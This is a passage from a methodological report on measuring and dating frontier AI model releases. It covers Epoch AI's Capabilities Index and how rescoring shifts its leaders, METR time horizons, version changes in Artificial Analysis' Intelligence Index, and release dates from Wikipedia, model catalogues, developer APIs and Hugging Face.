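o1's lead is 104 days here instead of 98 because the September data use the later of the two March dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's observation that no model since GPT-4 had led for 100 days or more therefore depends on a six-day difference in one date. Using publication dates throughout would cut o1's lead to 15 days, because o3's publication date in the table is 20 December 2024.

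The July launches set no records on the ECI, just as they set none on Artificial Analysis' index. The September data contain 20 models dated from 12 June to 13 August 2026, and none scored higher than Claude Fable 5.

### Records inside the error bars

Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the error bars. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

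Four of the 17 changes in the table, those in which Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 took the lead, were smaller than one point. If a new leader had to win by at least one point, GPT-4's lead would grow from 352 to 392 days, o3's from 55 to 113, and GPT-5's from 61 to 103. GPT-5.5 Pro would still have been in the lead on 1 September, after 131 days. There would be 13 leaders after GPT-4 instead of 17, but the median completed lead would rise only from 48 to about 53 days. The one-point cutoff is only illustrative, since the uncertainty differs between pairs of models.

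A minimum margin of this size therefore changes the typical lead fairly little, but it has more effect on the number of records and the ranking of the longest leads. For counting releases, it also matters that o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which count as new leaders despite gains of less than half a point, are more capable versions of existing models from the same company.

### How rescoring changes past records

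When Epoch AI analyzed lead lengths, GPT-5.5 Pro still led with a score of 161.29, above Claude Fable 5's 161.00. By 1 September, GPT-5.5 Pro's score had changed to 161.71 and Claude Fable 5's to 162.48, so Claude Fable 5 counted as having set a record on 9 June, its release date.

| Data | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Leader after 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-length analysis | 161.29 | 161.00 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
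| 1 September 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | Claude Fable 5 |

The change didn't require either model to improve. Epoch AI explains that it fits the index to all the data at once, so new results can shift the scores of models whose own data haven't changed. For example, if capable new models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and so do the scores of older models that did well on it. New tests of an existing model can also change its score directly.

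The index has also grown, from 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Overview* to 59 now. The first version of one benchmark, a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, had an error rate of 43 percent in its first three tiers and 40 percent in the fourth. Epoch AI rescales scores from that version to allow for the errors, and uses only the second version's score when a model has scores on both.

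Epoch AI says these adjustments are usually slight and rarely change the rankings much. Between the two sets of data, GPT-5.5 Pro rose by 0.42 points and Claude Fable 5 by 1.48. But even small adjustments matter under a rule that depends on which model ranks first. If Claude Fable 5 ranked just below GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for at least 131 days by September, the longest lead since GPT-4. Placing Claude Fable 5 just above it splits that period into a completed lead of 47 days and another of 84 days so far.

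In the September data, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo is dated 25 January 2024 and scores 125.98, only 0.21 below GPT-4. If a small change in scoring put it ahead, GPT-4's long lead would end on that day, after 317 days, and the list of record-setters would gain another model.

Epoch AI had already counted 17 leaders when GPT-5.5 Pro was in front, but the September table reaches 17 only by including Claude Fable 5. The older total may have included GPT-4 itself, or a model that has since lost its record, possibly Claude Opus 4.6. In the older data, Opus 4.6 beat the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, by 155.55 to 154.72, although GPT-5.3 Codex scored higher still on the same day. In the September data, Opus 4.6 falls just short, at 154.98 against 155.07.

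The list of leaders is therefore drawn up in hindsight. It suits questions about how capability has advanced, since later evidence should improve the scores. A study of how companies responded to losing first place would need saved copies of the table showing the scores available to them at the time.

### Two frontiers instead of one

Epoch AI's September analysis applied the record rule separately to reasoning models and other models to compare their progress. Reasoning models began with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. The analysis found 13 record-setters and growth of 14 points a year among reasoning models, and 10 record-setters and growth of 6 points a year among the rest.

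That makes 23 models that set a record, compared with 18 on the single frontier, including GPT-4. The five extra models beat every earlier non-reasoning model but scored below a reasoning model that was already out. They are the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored about five points less than o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

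All five fall within a few months, so the split strongly affects the measured pace for that period. From 12 September 2024 to 27 February 2025, the single frontier has two record-setters, 96 days apart. The combined list from both frontiers has seven, with an average gap of 28 days. In that list, o1 and the December version of Gemini 2.0 Flash appear six days apart, although neither took the lead from the other.

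The result also depends on how Epoch AI sorts models into reasoning and non-reasoning. For simplicity, it treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model and every model up to that point as non-reasoning, except for seven that it names. One of the seven is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI had tested both with and without reasoning. It came out three days before GPT-4.5 and scored 141.80, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.63. Counting it as a non-reasoning model would add it to that group's record-setters and remove GPT-4.5.

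A separate frontier is reasonable for comparing two technical approaches. A single frontier is better for measuring how often the best available model changes, because a customer could already use the stronger reasoning model.

### METR's time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks progress with a different measure, the 50% *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date to estimate how quickly the frontier is advancing.

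According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes a result once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. It tries to test notable releases, but its capacity is limited and it gives priority to tests that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. It warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable models. After the update of 8 May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

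Testing usually takes at least one or two weeks, and publication can take longer. METR added GPT-5.4 in April 2026, 36 days after its release, and Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after its release. A count based on METR's results should therefore use the models' release dates rather than the dates METR added them, but the latest months will still be incomplete.

Within this selection, METR separately counts the state-of-the-art models, presumably those with a longer time horizon than any earlier model in the set. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The number marked as state of the art fell from 17 to 11. METR left out some models because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the testing software. It left out others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely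 to affect the trend.

For example, this removed two records from mid-2025. Under the old estimates, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes, Grok 4 had 109, Claude Opus 4.1 had 114 and GPT-5 had 138. They were released in that order, so each of the last three set a record, 84, 27 and 2 days after the model before it. METR didn't re-estimate Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in January, so in the new data the next record after o3, at 121 minutes, is GPT-5, at 214 minutes, 113 days later.

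Rescoring also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly because METR's estimates went down for older models and up for recent ones. Most of the new estimates remained within the old error bars, which were wide enough to allow for large changes. The new error bars are also wide. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

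In a note on the limitations of its time horizon measure, METR (2026) wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, Claude Fable 5's lead of 0.77 points over GPT-5.5 Pro would equal a time horizon about 11 percent longer. Epoch AI's rule counts this lead as a new record, though METR would consider it too small to matter.

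Strong models have also made METR's measurements less precise. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that model capabilities were getting harder to measure. When there are too few difficult tasks to distinguish the strongest models, a list of record-setting models can miss a real advance or credit one to the wrong model.

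## Artificial Analysis: an undefined release date and an index that changes version

Artificial Analysis sells data on the ability, price and speed of AI models. It tests some prominent models on the day they come out, so its charts are a convenient, up-to-date record of the frontier.

Artificial Analysis's long-run chart plots models' scores against their release dates and marks the highest score to date. People use it to judge how quickly models are released and how far apart competitors' scores are. In a recorded talk, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis argued that progress had not slowed and said there were "more dots on this chart than ever". However, the number of dots also depends on how many models the company tests.

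Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, used the scores to measure how far open-weight models trailed proprietary ones. For each month, Dborin looked up how long ago the best proprietary model had reached the current score of the best open-weight model. This lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust the result, and the same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an almost flat average lag of just under five months.

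### What the release date might mean

Artificial Analysis lets customers download its data through an API. In the API's specification, the company describes the `release_date` field only as a date, gives 13 May 2024 as an example and allows the field to be empty. It doesn't say whether the date marks an announcement, the start of API access or the publication of weights. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines "model", "endpoint", "provider" and "open weights", but not "release".

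An empty release date is also ambiguous. Artificial Analysis leaves a value empty when it is "not measured" or "not applicable", so a user can't tell whether a model is unreleased or Artificial Analysis has no date for it.

Artificial Analysis's articles give some clues to how it dates releases, but only for models whose release stages fell on different days. GPT-6 Astra gives no clue, because OpenAI launched it on 3 September 2026 and Artificial Analysis published its test results the same day. In its July post, Artificial Analysis wrote that the GPT-5.6 models had followed within two days of Grok 4.5, which launched on 8 July. That fits GPT-5.6's opening to all customers on 9 July, not its preview on 26 June. Artificial Analysis also lists open models before their weights are available. In October it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model, with a note that Moonshot AI had not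 yet released the weights.

Artificial Analysis therefore probably dates a model from the day it becomes generally available to customers. This is an inference from a few articles, and the database may use a different rule.

### One model, several rows

Artificial Analysis often gives each reasoning level of a model, or *effort setting*, its own row. The changelog on its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* recorded "GPT-6 Astra (low)" and "GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)" as separate new evaluations on 3 September. Counting these two settings and the "max" setting as separate releases would give three releases that day, with two gaps of zero days between them.

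Listing each setting of a model in its own row also affects rankings. In July 2026, two settings of Claude Opus 5 held first and second place in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. A copy of the table from 31 May, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, has GPT-5.5 in three of the top six places, with scores of 60, 59 and 57. A rule that included the top six rows of that copy would cover only four models.

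The trend charts avoid this by showing only each model's highest-scoring setting, but that setting can be very different from the one most customers use. When it launched version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much per task. The low-effort score was one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

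Anyone using the raw data has to merge each model's rows themselves. The specification has no field for the effort setting or for the model a row belongs to, so they can only work out both from the name, such as "GLM-5.3 (Max)".

### Models without public access

Some charts of leading models include the label "No publicly available API". A model with this label can be the company's highest scorer even though outside developers can't call it. A dataset that dates releases by API availability would have to leave it out.

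The API also has a `trusted_access` flag. Artificial Analysis sets it to true for security models with deliberately weakened safeguards, which developers offer only through their own trusted-access programmes. The flag doesn't cover every model that developers restrict to selected users. Only paying subscribers receive it, so users of the free data can't filter on it.

Access can also change after a release. On 16 June 2026, a week after Claude Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first with a score of 60 but noted that it was unavailable. The runner-up scored 56, so the frontier available to customers was four points below the top score.

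### Why the index changes version

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. As models improve, Artificial Analysis replaces tests that have become too easy, and a model's average falls even though the model hasn't changed. For example, the specification's example row for GLM-5.3 lists a score of 84 percent on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 42 percent on its replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model scored 42 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 18 percent on the refined version that replaced it.

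The version number shows how much has changed:

- A major change, such as 4.3 to 5.0, substantially alters the definition of the index or how to interpret it.
- A minor change, such as 4.0 to 4.1, can bring new tests, graders or weights.
- A patch, such as 5.0 to 5.0.1, makes less significant changes of the same kinds.

Artificial Analysis advises users to interpret scores within the same major version. According to the history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 lasted a single day in August 2025, while version 4.0 lasted from January to June 2026. The highest reported score has moved down as well as up:

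| Version | Date | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| 4.0 | 31 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| 4.1 | 17 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

The figures for GPT-5.2 come from the news site Aigazine and from DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The model's score fell by 22 points, or 30 percent. The pseudonymous writer datamager recovered old versions of the leaderboard from the Internet Archive and found that one version change had moved scores by about 30 percent on average, and by up to 50 percent for the worst-hit model.

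Scores from the same major version aren't always comparable either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 under version 4.0 and 56 under version 4.1. Even a patch can separate models that were tied. Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 4.1.1 as a minor update that raised scores slightly and left rankings largely consistent. GPT-5.6 Luna and Z AI's GLM-5.2 had both scored 51 in July. On 17 August, the software developer Simon Willison reported 52 for Luna and 53 for GLM-5.2 in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*. The API's version field omits the patch number, so a user who wants to spot such changes also has to save the download date.

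New versions of the index can also come out in the middle of a cluster of releases. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, then introduced version 4.2 the next day and version 4.3 on 7 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Because of these version changes, a list of first-day scores would compare Astra's score with scores from a different set of tests for models released two weeks later.

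### What happens to "took the top spot"

On 22 September, under version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis announced on its *Articles* page that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first. Six days later, it ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 second. When version 5 replaced version 4 in October, Opus 5.5 stayed first with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra, which had come out before either Claude model, was second with 57. The new version would therefore remove Sonnet 5.5 from a list of models that reached the top two, even though the models had not changed. A list of models that took first place would keep its September entry for Opus 5.5.

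The move from version 3 to version 4 had more effect on first place. In version 3.0, GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out a few weeks earlier, so it didn't set a record under a rule that requires a higher score. In version 4.0, GPT-5.2 was alone in first place and would count as a record-setter from December 2025. (The published scores are whole numbers, so the tie may have hidden a small difference.)

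Mixing versions gives a much worse result. Suppose an analyst saved every model's first published score and counted a record whenever a new score beat all the earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro's 73 points under version 3.0 would still be the record in early August 2026, when the best model had 63. The analyst would find no change of leader for more than eight months, while Epoch's Capabilities Index has five in the same period.

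Fixed thresholds have the same problem. In July, Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model above 50 and described the frontier as having opened up. When version 5 came out in October, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with exactly 50. By the same threshold, four labs would seem to have dropped out of the frontier in three months, although the main change was to the tests. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model also grew, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5.

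There are two reasonable ways to apply a record rule to this index. One is to keep the ranking that Artificial Analysis published at each launch, under the version then in force. This suits a study of how companies reacted to one another, and it is fairly stable within a version. For example, one test of knowledge work, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a score based on comparisons between models that can shift as new models join. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index and converts it as follows:

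contribution to the index = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a rating of 1812, gets about 9.8 points from this test. If its published rating later changes because stronger models are added, the test's contribution to its index score stays the same.

The other way is to rank old and new models under a single version, but few older models have scores under version 5. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, keeps a gallery of 110 language models and their designs. Of these, 87 had a matching page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total on 2 November, six days after the launch. Some of those totals may be estimates, which the site can publish while a full evaluation is pending. Coverage may be better at the frontier, because the gallery probably contains few leading closed models, whose designs companies rarely describe in enough detail. But the oldest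 of the dozen models named in the version 5 launch article appears to be GLM-5.3, dated 18 August 2026, so a record list based on version 5 alone might not go back much further.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a separate scale, the Progress Index, with version 5. The long-run charts now use it, while the Intelligence Index is still used to compare current models. Artificial Analysis describes the Progress Index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the statistical method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. With this method, a harder test doesn't necessarily make models look weaker.

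GLM-5.3's two Terminal-Bench scores show how the method can connect old models with new tests. If scores on both versions rise with capability at the same rate, the model's 84 percent on version 2.1 and 42 percent on version 4.0 imply how much harder version 4.0 is. An older model that scored 70 percent on version 2.1 but was never tested on version 4.0 should then score about 24 percent on it. A real estimate would combine many models and tests, since a single model may be unusually good or bad at a particular test.

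datamager had already built a similar index from the company's data, with OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1200. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scored 530 and the frontier in the summer of 2026 stood at 1900. Adding new tests changed none of the old scores, but only because datamager had chosen to freeze them. The short description of the Progress Index leaves open whether Artificial Analysis does the same. If it re-estimates all models together, past leaders could change, as they have in Epoch's Capabilities Index.

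The order of models on such a scale is probably more reliable than the distances between them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a comparable scale to measure how fast quality-adjusted AI prices had fallen. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price trend, originally 0.73 log points a year, moved by 0.49. A list of record-setters depends only on the order, so it should be more reliable than a claim about how far the frontier has moved, although nearly equal leaders could still swap places.

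*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection, that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The Progress Index doesn't require every model to take the same tests, but it assumes that the exam questions of earlier versions and the long agent tasks of version 5 measure the same general capability. This assumption is harder to defend over several years than over a few months.

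The new scale is a clear improvement for measuring the lag of open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the day Dborin's line had reached zero, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Those lags count back to 1 September and 9 June, the release dates of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, which were presumably the comparison models. Unlike the gap in index points, a lag in days doesn't jump when the Intelligence Index changes version. But it depends on the proprietary models' release dates, so dating Claude Fable 5 a week later would make Ergo's lag a week shorter.

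## Community timelines, model catalogues and developers' own timestamps

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis have staff who maintain their data. Other lists depend on volunteers, and some dates come straight from the systems that serve or store the models. These sources are often easy to search and download, but fields such as "release date" and "created" can record different events.

### Wikipedia's list and its footnote

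Wikipedia's *List of large language models* starts with OpenAI's GPT-1 in June 2018 and has grown to about 200 rows. A footnote defines the release date as the day documentation of the model's architecture first came out. This definition made sense when companies introduced most models in research papers, but the list's volunteer editors don't apply it consistently.

GPT-3 fits the definition. Its listed date is May 2020, and OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper at the end of that month, about two weeks before opening a test version of its API.

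GPT-4 is dated March 2023, the month it launched. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other architectural details from its technical report, citing competition and safety. A strict reading of the footnote would leave GPT-4 and most closed models since then without a release date.

The list dates IBM's Granite 13b to July 2023, but IBM announced the Granite series on 7 September of that year and published the first paper four days later.

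Most recent rows have an exact day, but the editors have treated previews and limited releases in several ways:

| Model | Preview or limited release (2026) | General or official release (2026) | Date in Wikipedia's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 30 September |
| Motif 3 | 21 July | 13 August | 21 July |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | 13 August | 13 August |
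| Hy3 | 23 April | 6 July | Both, in separate rows |

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each spent 13 days in limited release, but the list dates GPT-5.6 from the end of that period and Gemini 4 Argon from the beginning. As a result, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have released models on three consecutive days: Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Gemini 4 Argon's general release came two weeks after GPT-6.1's. A footnote gives the later date, but anyone who copies only the date column will miss it.

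The list is also a poor guide to the yearly pace of releases. It has 33 rows for 2025 and more than 85 for 2026 up to late November. Part of this increase probably comes from thinner coverage of 2025, since the list omits GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2, both released that year.

Wikipedia editors correct mistakes in the list. In early 2026, it listed Sarvam-1, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, with 105 billion parameters and dated it 18 February 2026. The list now dates Sarvam-1 to October 2024, with 2 billion parameters, and has separate rows for the larger models of February 2026. Editors also replaced an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, dated 29 September 2025, with the version dated 1 December. Both changes moved rows between quarters, so two people who copied the list a few months apart could report different counts for the same period.

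### Alan Thompson's table of announcements

Alan Thompson's *Models Table*, on the site LifeArchitect.ai, covers more than 800 language models. Its date column is headed "Announced" and gives only a month and year, which is too coarse for studying clusters of releases. A model dated March and another dated April could be anywhere from 1 to 60 days apart.

Thompson includes models that the public has never been able to use. A column marks each model green if people can access it, yellow if the developer has only shown a video or scripted demonstration, and red if it has stayed in the lab. A count of releases would therefore include only the green rows. Even these rows give the announcement date, and the table has no column for when access began. OpenAI's o3 has two rows, one for the 2024 preview and one for the 2025 model.

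The inclusion rule is very broad. The table includes the main chatbots, but also robotics models, protein models and a Samsung model with 7 million parameters. For tracking the frontier, the most useful column is probably a yes-or-no tag for models that were state of the art at launch. Thompson doesn't define that tag by a particular benchmark or margin.

Comparing Thompson's table with Wikipedia's list can expose errors. Wikipedia's editors date Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to 26 January 2025, but Thompson lists it under 2024, next to models from September of that year. Wikipedia's row describes a family of models with up to 72 billion parameters, which matches Thompson's 2024 entry. The January date may belong to Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model that Thompson lists under 2025.

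### Models.dev and the problem of one file per provider

Programmers use model catalogues to look up prices, technical limits and the names they need to call a model. These catalogues often have a row for each *provider*, meaning a company that runs the model for customers. A provider may be the developer or a separate hosting company.

Models.dev is an open catalogue that anyone can edit by submitting changes through GitHub. Each model has a text file for every provider that offers it. The required `release_date` field holds the "first public release date", as a full date or just a year and month. The `last_updated` field holds only the date of the most recent update, so the current file doesn't show a model's sequence of point releases. An optional status field marks models as alpha, beta or deprecated, but doesn't record when a model left beta.

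In an earlier version of Models.dev, every provider's file for a model repeated its release date. If five companies hosted a model, five contributors might enter the date separately. Some might use the date the model was first released anywhere, and others the date that provider began offering it.

Official sources give different release dates for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported the release on 16 April 2026, and Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available that day in its own products, its API and several cloud services, including Google's. But Google Cloud gives the release date as 15 April, and Anthropic's model list gave 14 April, according to hikari-dev's *Obtaining a List of Claude Models Using the Anthropic API* (2026). If three contributors each entered a different one of these dates,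 a program that removed duplicates only when both name and date matched would count three releases.

Models.dev now has a shared record for each model, separate from the providers' files. A provider's file can point to this record and inherit its release date, which removes much of the duplication. However, any value in the provider's file overrides the shared one, so providers' dates can still conflict. The shared records can be downloaded on their own as `models.json`, which is the better starting point for counting releases.

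GitHub automatically checks that each submission has the required fields and the right format, but not that its dates are correct. The instructions for contributors include a sample file with a release date of 19 February 2025, and a submission that kept this date by mistake would still pass. The catalogue has a source field for benchmark scores but none for release dates. A shared record can include general links, but these may not lead to the announcement.

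Catalogues can also list a variant of an existing model in a separate row with a later date. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models through a single API, has a row for "Claude Opus 4.6 (Fast)" created on 7 April 2026, two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the fast version as having identical capabilities at a higher speed and price. The fast version is therefore a new product in a study of prices but a duplicate in a study of AI capabilities.

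A model can also change its name. OpenRouter added an anonymous model, "Owl Alpha", on 28 April 2026. It was a preview of LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan released on 30 June. A program that matches names exactly would count them as two models, 63 days apart.

### LLM Gateway's two dates

LLM Gateway's *When every LLM was released* records both the developer's official release date for each model and the date LLM Gateway, which also sells access to many models, added it to its service. An old model therefore need not look new when the company adds it. The difference between the dates also shows how quickly the catalogue is updated. LLM Gateway says new models usually appear within 48 hours.

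Adding a second date doesn't correct an error in the first. On 9 October 2026, the newest model in the catalogue was Reka Edge 2603, with an official release date of that day. The number in its name looks like a version stamp for March 2026, so the date is worth checking against the developer's announcement before counting the model as an October release.

The catalogue's yearly totals have a more serious limitation. LLM Gateway listed 429 models in October 2026, two of them from 2022 and the rest distributed as follows:

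| Release year | Models in LLM Gateway | Rows in Wikipedia's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 24 |
| 2024 | 49 | 28 |
| 2025 | 186 | 33 |
| 2026 | 184 by 9 October | More than 85 by late November |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of models in the catalogue rose more than twentyfold, while Wikipedia's total rose by less than half. A company that sells access to models has little reason to add ones that customers no longer want, so the catalogue's coverage of earlier years is thin. Many of the newer entries are also not frontier language models. The latest releases in October included image and video generators. The company put a "Flagship" label on Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol.

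### Creation dates from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic comes closest to providing an API date that could settle disputes over when a model was released. Its API documentation, *List Models*, defines the field `created_at` as the time of the model's release. If Anthropic doesn't know that time, it may enter an "epoch value", a placeholder that is usually 1 January 1970, the day from which many computer systems count time. The term has nothing to do with Epoch AI. A single placeholder would stretch a dataset back by half a century and make the average gap between releases meaningless.

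The list that hikari-dev downloaded in May 2026 contains nine models. Wikipedia's list covers eight of them and gives the same date for six. Anthropic's date is one day earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 and two days earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because staff registered those models in the system shortly before launch. Anthropic's dates are therefore fairly reliable to within a few days, but too imprecise to show which of two companies released a model first in the same week. They are still better than the dates in model identifiers. For example, the identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, but hikari-dev's copy dates the model to 24 November 2025.

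By default, Anthropic's model list leaves out retired models and returns at most 20 results at a time. The May 2026 copy goes back only to May 2025 and omits Claude 3 and earlier models. To build a history, a user has to request retired models and read every page of results. Anthropic also includes a field for the model's line, such as Opus or Sonnet, and warns users not to guess the line from the identifier. The field makes it easier to count updates within a line.

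The dates in the documentation's examples are unreliable. The current example gives Claude Opus 5.5 a creation date of 21 September 2026, the day before its launch, and a retirement date in 2019. An older example from Anthropic pairs Claude Sonnet 4 with 19 February 2025, three months before that model came out. A program that collects dates from web pages could easily record these as real.

OpenAI's equivalent field is `created`, which OpenAI's *Models* defines only as the time when "the model was created", without mentioning release. That could be the day OpenAI added the model to its system, which might come before public access. The API also has a field for a planned shutdown date, but none for the date of announcement or general availability.

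OpenAI stores each model's creation time as a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Converting it to a date can introduce a one-day error. A model that appears at 6 p.m. in San Francisco on 5 March gets a timestamp of 2 a.m. UTC on 6 March. A dataset should use the same time zone throughout, or two releases on the same afternoon may be recorded under different dates.

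### When a Hugging Face repository predates the release

The usual source of dates for open-weight models is Hugging Face, a site where developers post model files. Each model has its own *repository*, or folder, with a `created_at` date. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* defines this as the repository's creation date and gives the earliest possible value as 23:29:04 UTC on 2 March 2022, when the site began storing creation dates.

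Older repositories on Hugging Face all have the same recorded creation time, in March 2022. In one table of models, seven adapted versions of Google's language model BERT share that time, down to the second. Another dataset on Hugging Face has modification dates going back to December 2020 but no creation date before March 2022, so some models have modification dates more than a year before their recorded creation. An analyst who didn't know about the cutoff might mistake the shared date for a surge in releases.

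For newer models, the creation date can be earlier than the release date. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an owner can make a repository private and switch it to public later. While it is private, other users can't find it in searches or open it. A company can therefore create a repository, spend weeks uploading and testing files, and make it public on launch day without changing its creation date. It can also publish an empty repository first and add the weights later.

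The creation date is the earliest day the repository could have been public. To find the weights date, a researcher can also check when the developer uploaded the weight files, then confirm public access through the announcement or an archived copy of the page. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but released its weights on 27 July, so a repository created on 16 July would not show that anyone could download the model that day.

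Frontier releases are also hard to count on Hugging Face because it hosts more than 2 million models, many of them users' adaptations or compressed copies of existing ones. It makes sense to start with the developers' official accounts and then merge repositories that contain different sizes or formats of the same model.

### Coverage, speed and sources compared

| List | Coverage | When a model appears | Source for the date |
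|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | About 200 language models | When a volunteer adds it | References, which vary by row |
| *Models Table* | More than 800 models, some never released | When Thompson adds it | Often a link to a paper or model card |
| Models.dev | Models available through many providers | When a contributor submits it | No dedicated field |
| LLM Gateway | 429 models in October 2026 | Usually within 48 hours | Developers' announcements |
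| Anthropic's model list | Anthropic only | Around launch | Anthropic's own record |
| Hugging Face | More than 2 million models | When someone creates the repository | Automatic timestamp |

Wikipedia and Models.dev have the best correction histories because both keep earlier versions of their pages or files. A researcher can see when an editor changed a date and often why. An API returns only its current values, so users have to save each download to notice changes.

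The automatic dates are quick to collect and precise, but they record events inside a computer system that may happen before the release. The volunteers' dates take more work and contain more mistakes, though a person has at least tried to decide when the model came out. Researchers studying a few dozen frontier models can use these lists just to find candidates and then take every date from the developer's announcement, but larger studies will need to combine lists.

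### How to merge two lists

1. Match the names. Put the developer, model line, version and variant in separate columns, since the same model may be "claude-opus-4-6" in one list and "claude-opus-4.6" in another. Keep a table of aliases for models that changed names, such as Owl Alpha and LongCat-2.0. Another pair is Grok-2 and Grok 2.5, the name xAI used when it re-released the model in August 2025.
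2. Keep both dates. Give each list its own column, and don't average the dates or overwrite one with the other. If a list gives only a month, leave the day blank.
3. Record the source. For each date, save the list's name, its definition of the date, a link and the day of the download. This also helps to identify lists that copied from each other, whose agreement is weak evidence.
4. Flag disagreements. Treat known placeholders as missing values, then calculate the difference between the dates. Check any difference against the developer's announcement, and enter the chosen date in a third column.

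Applied to Wikipedia's list and Anthropic's model list of May 2026, the procedure gives results like these:

| Model | Wikipedia | Anthropic's model list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025, for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Same date, but one row against two |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 15 October 2025 | Missing from Wikipedia |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Match |
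| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4 February 2026 | Flag: one day apart |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 14 April 2026 | Flag: two days apart |

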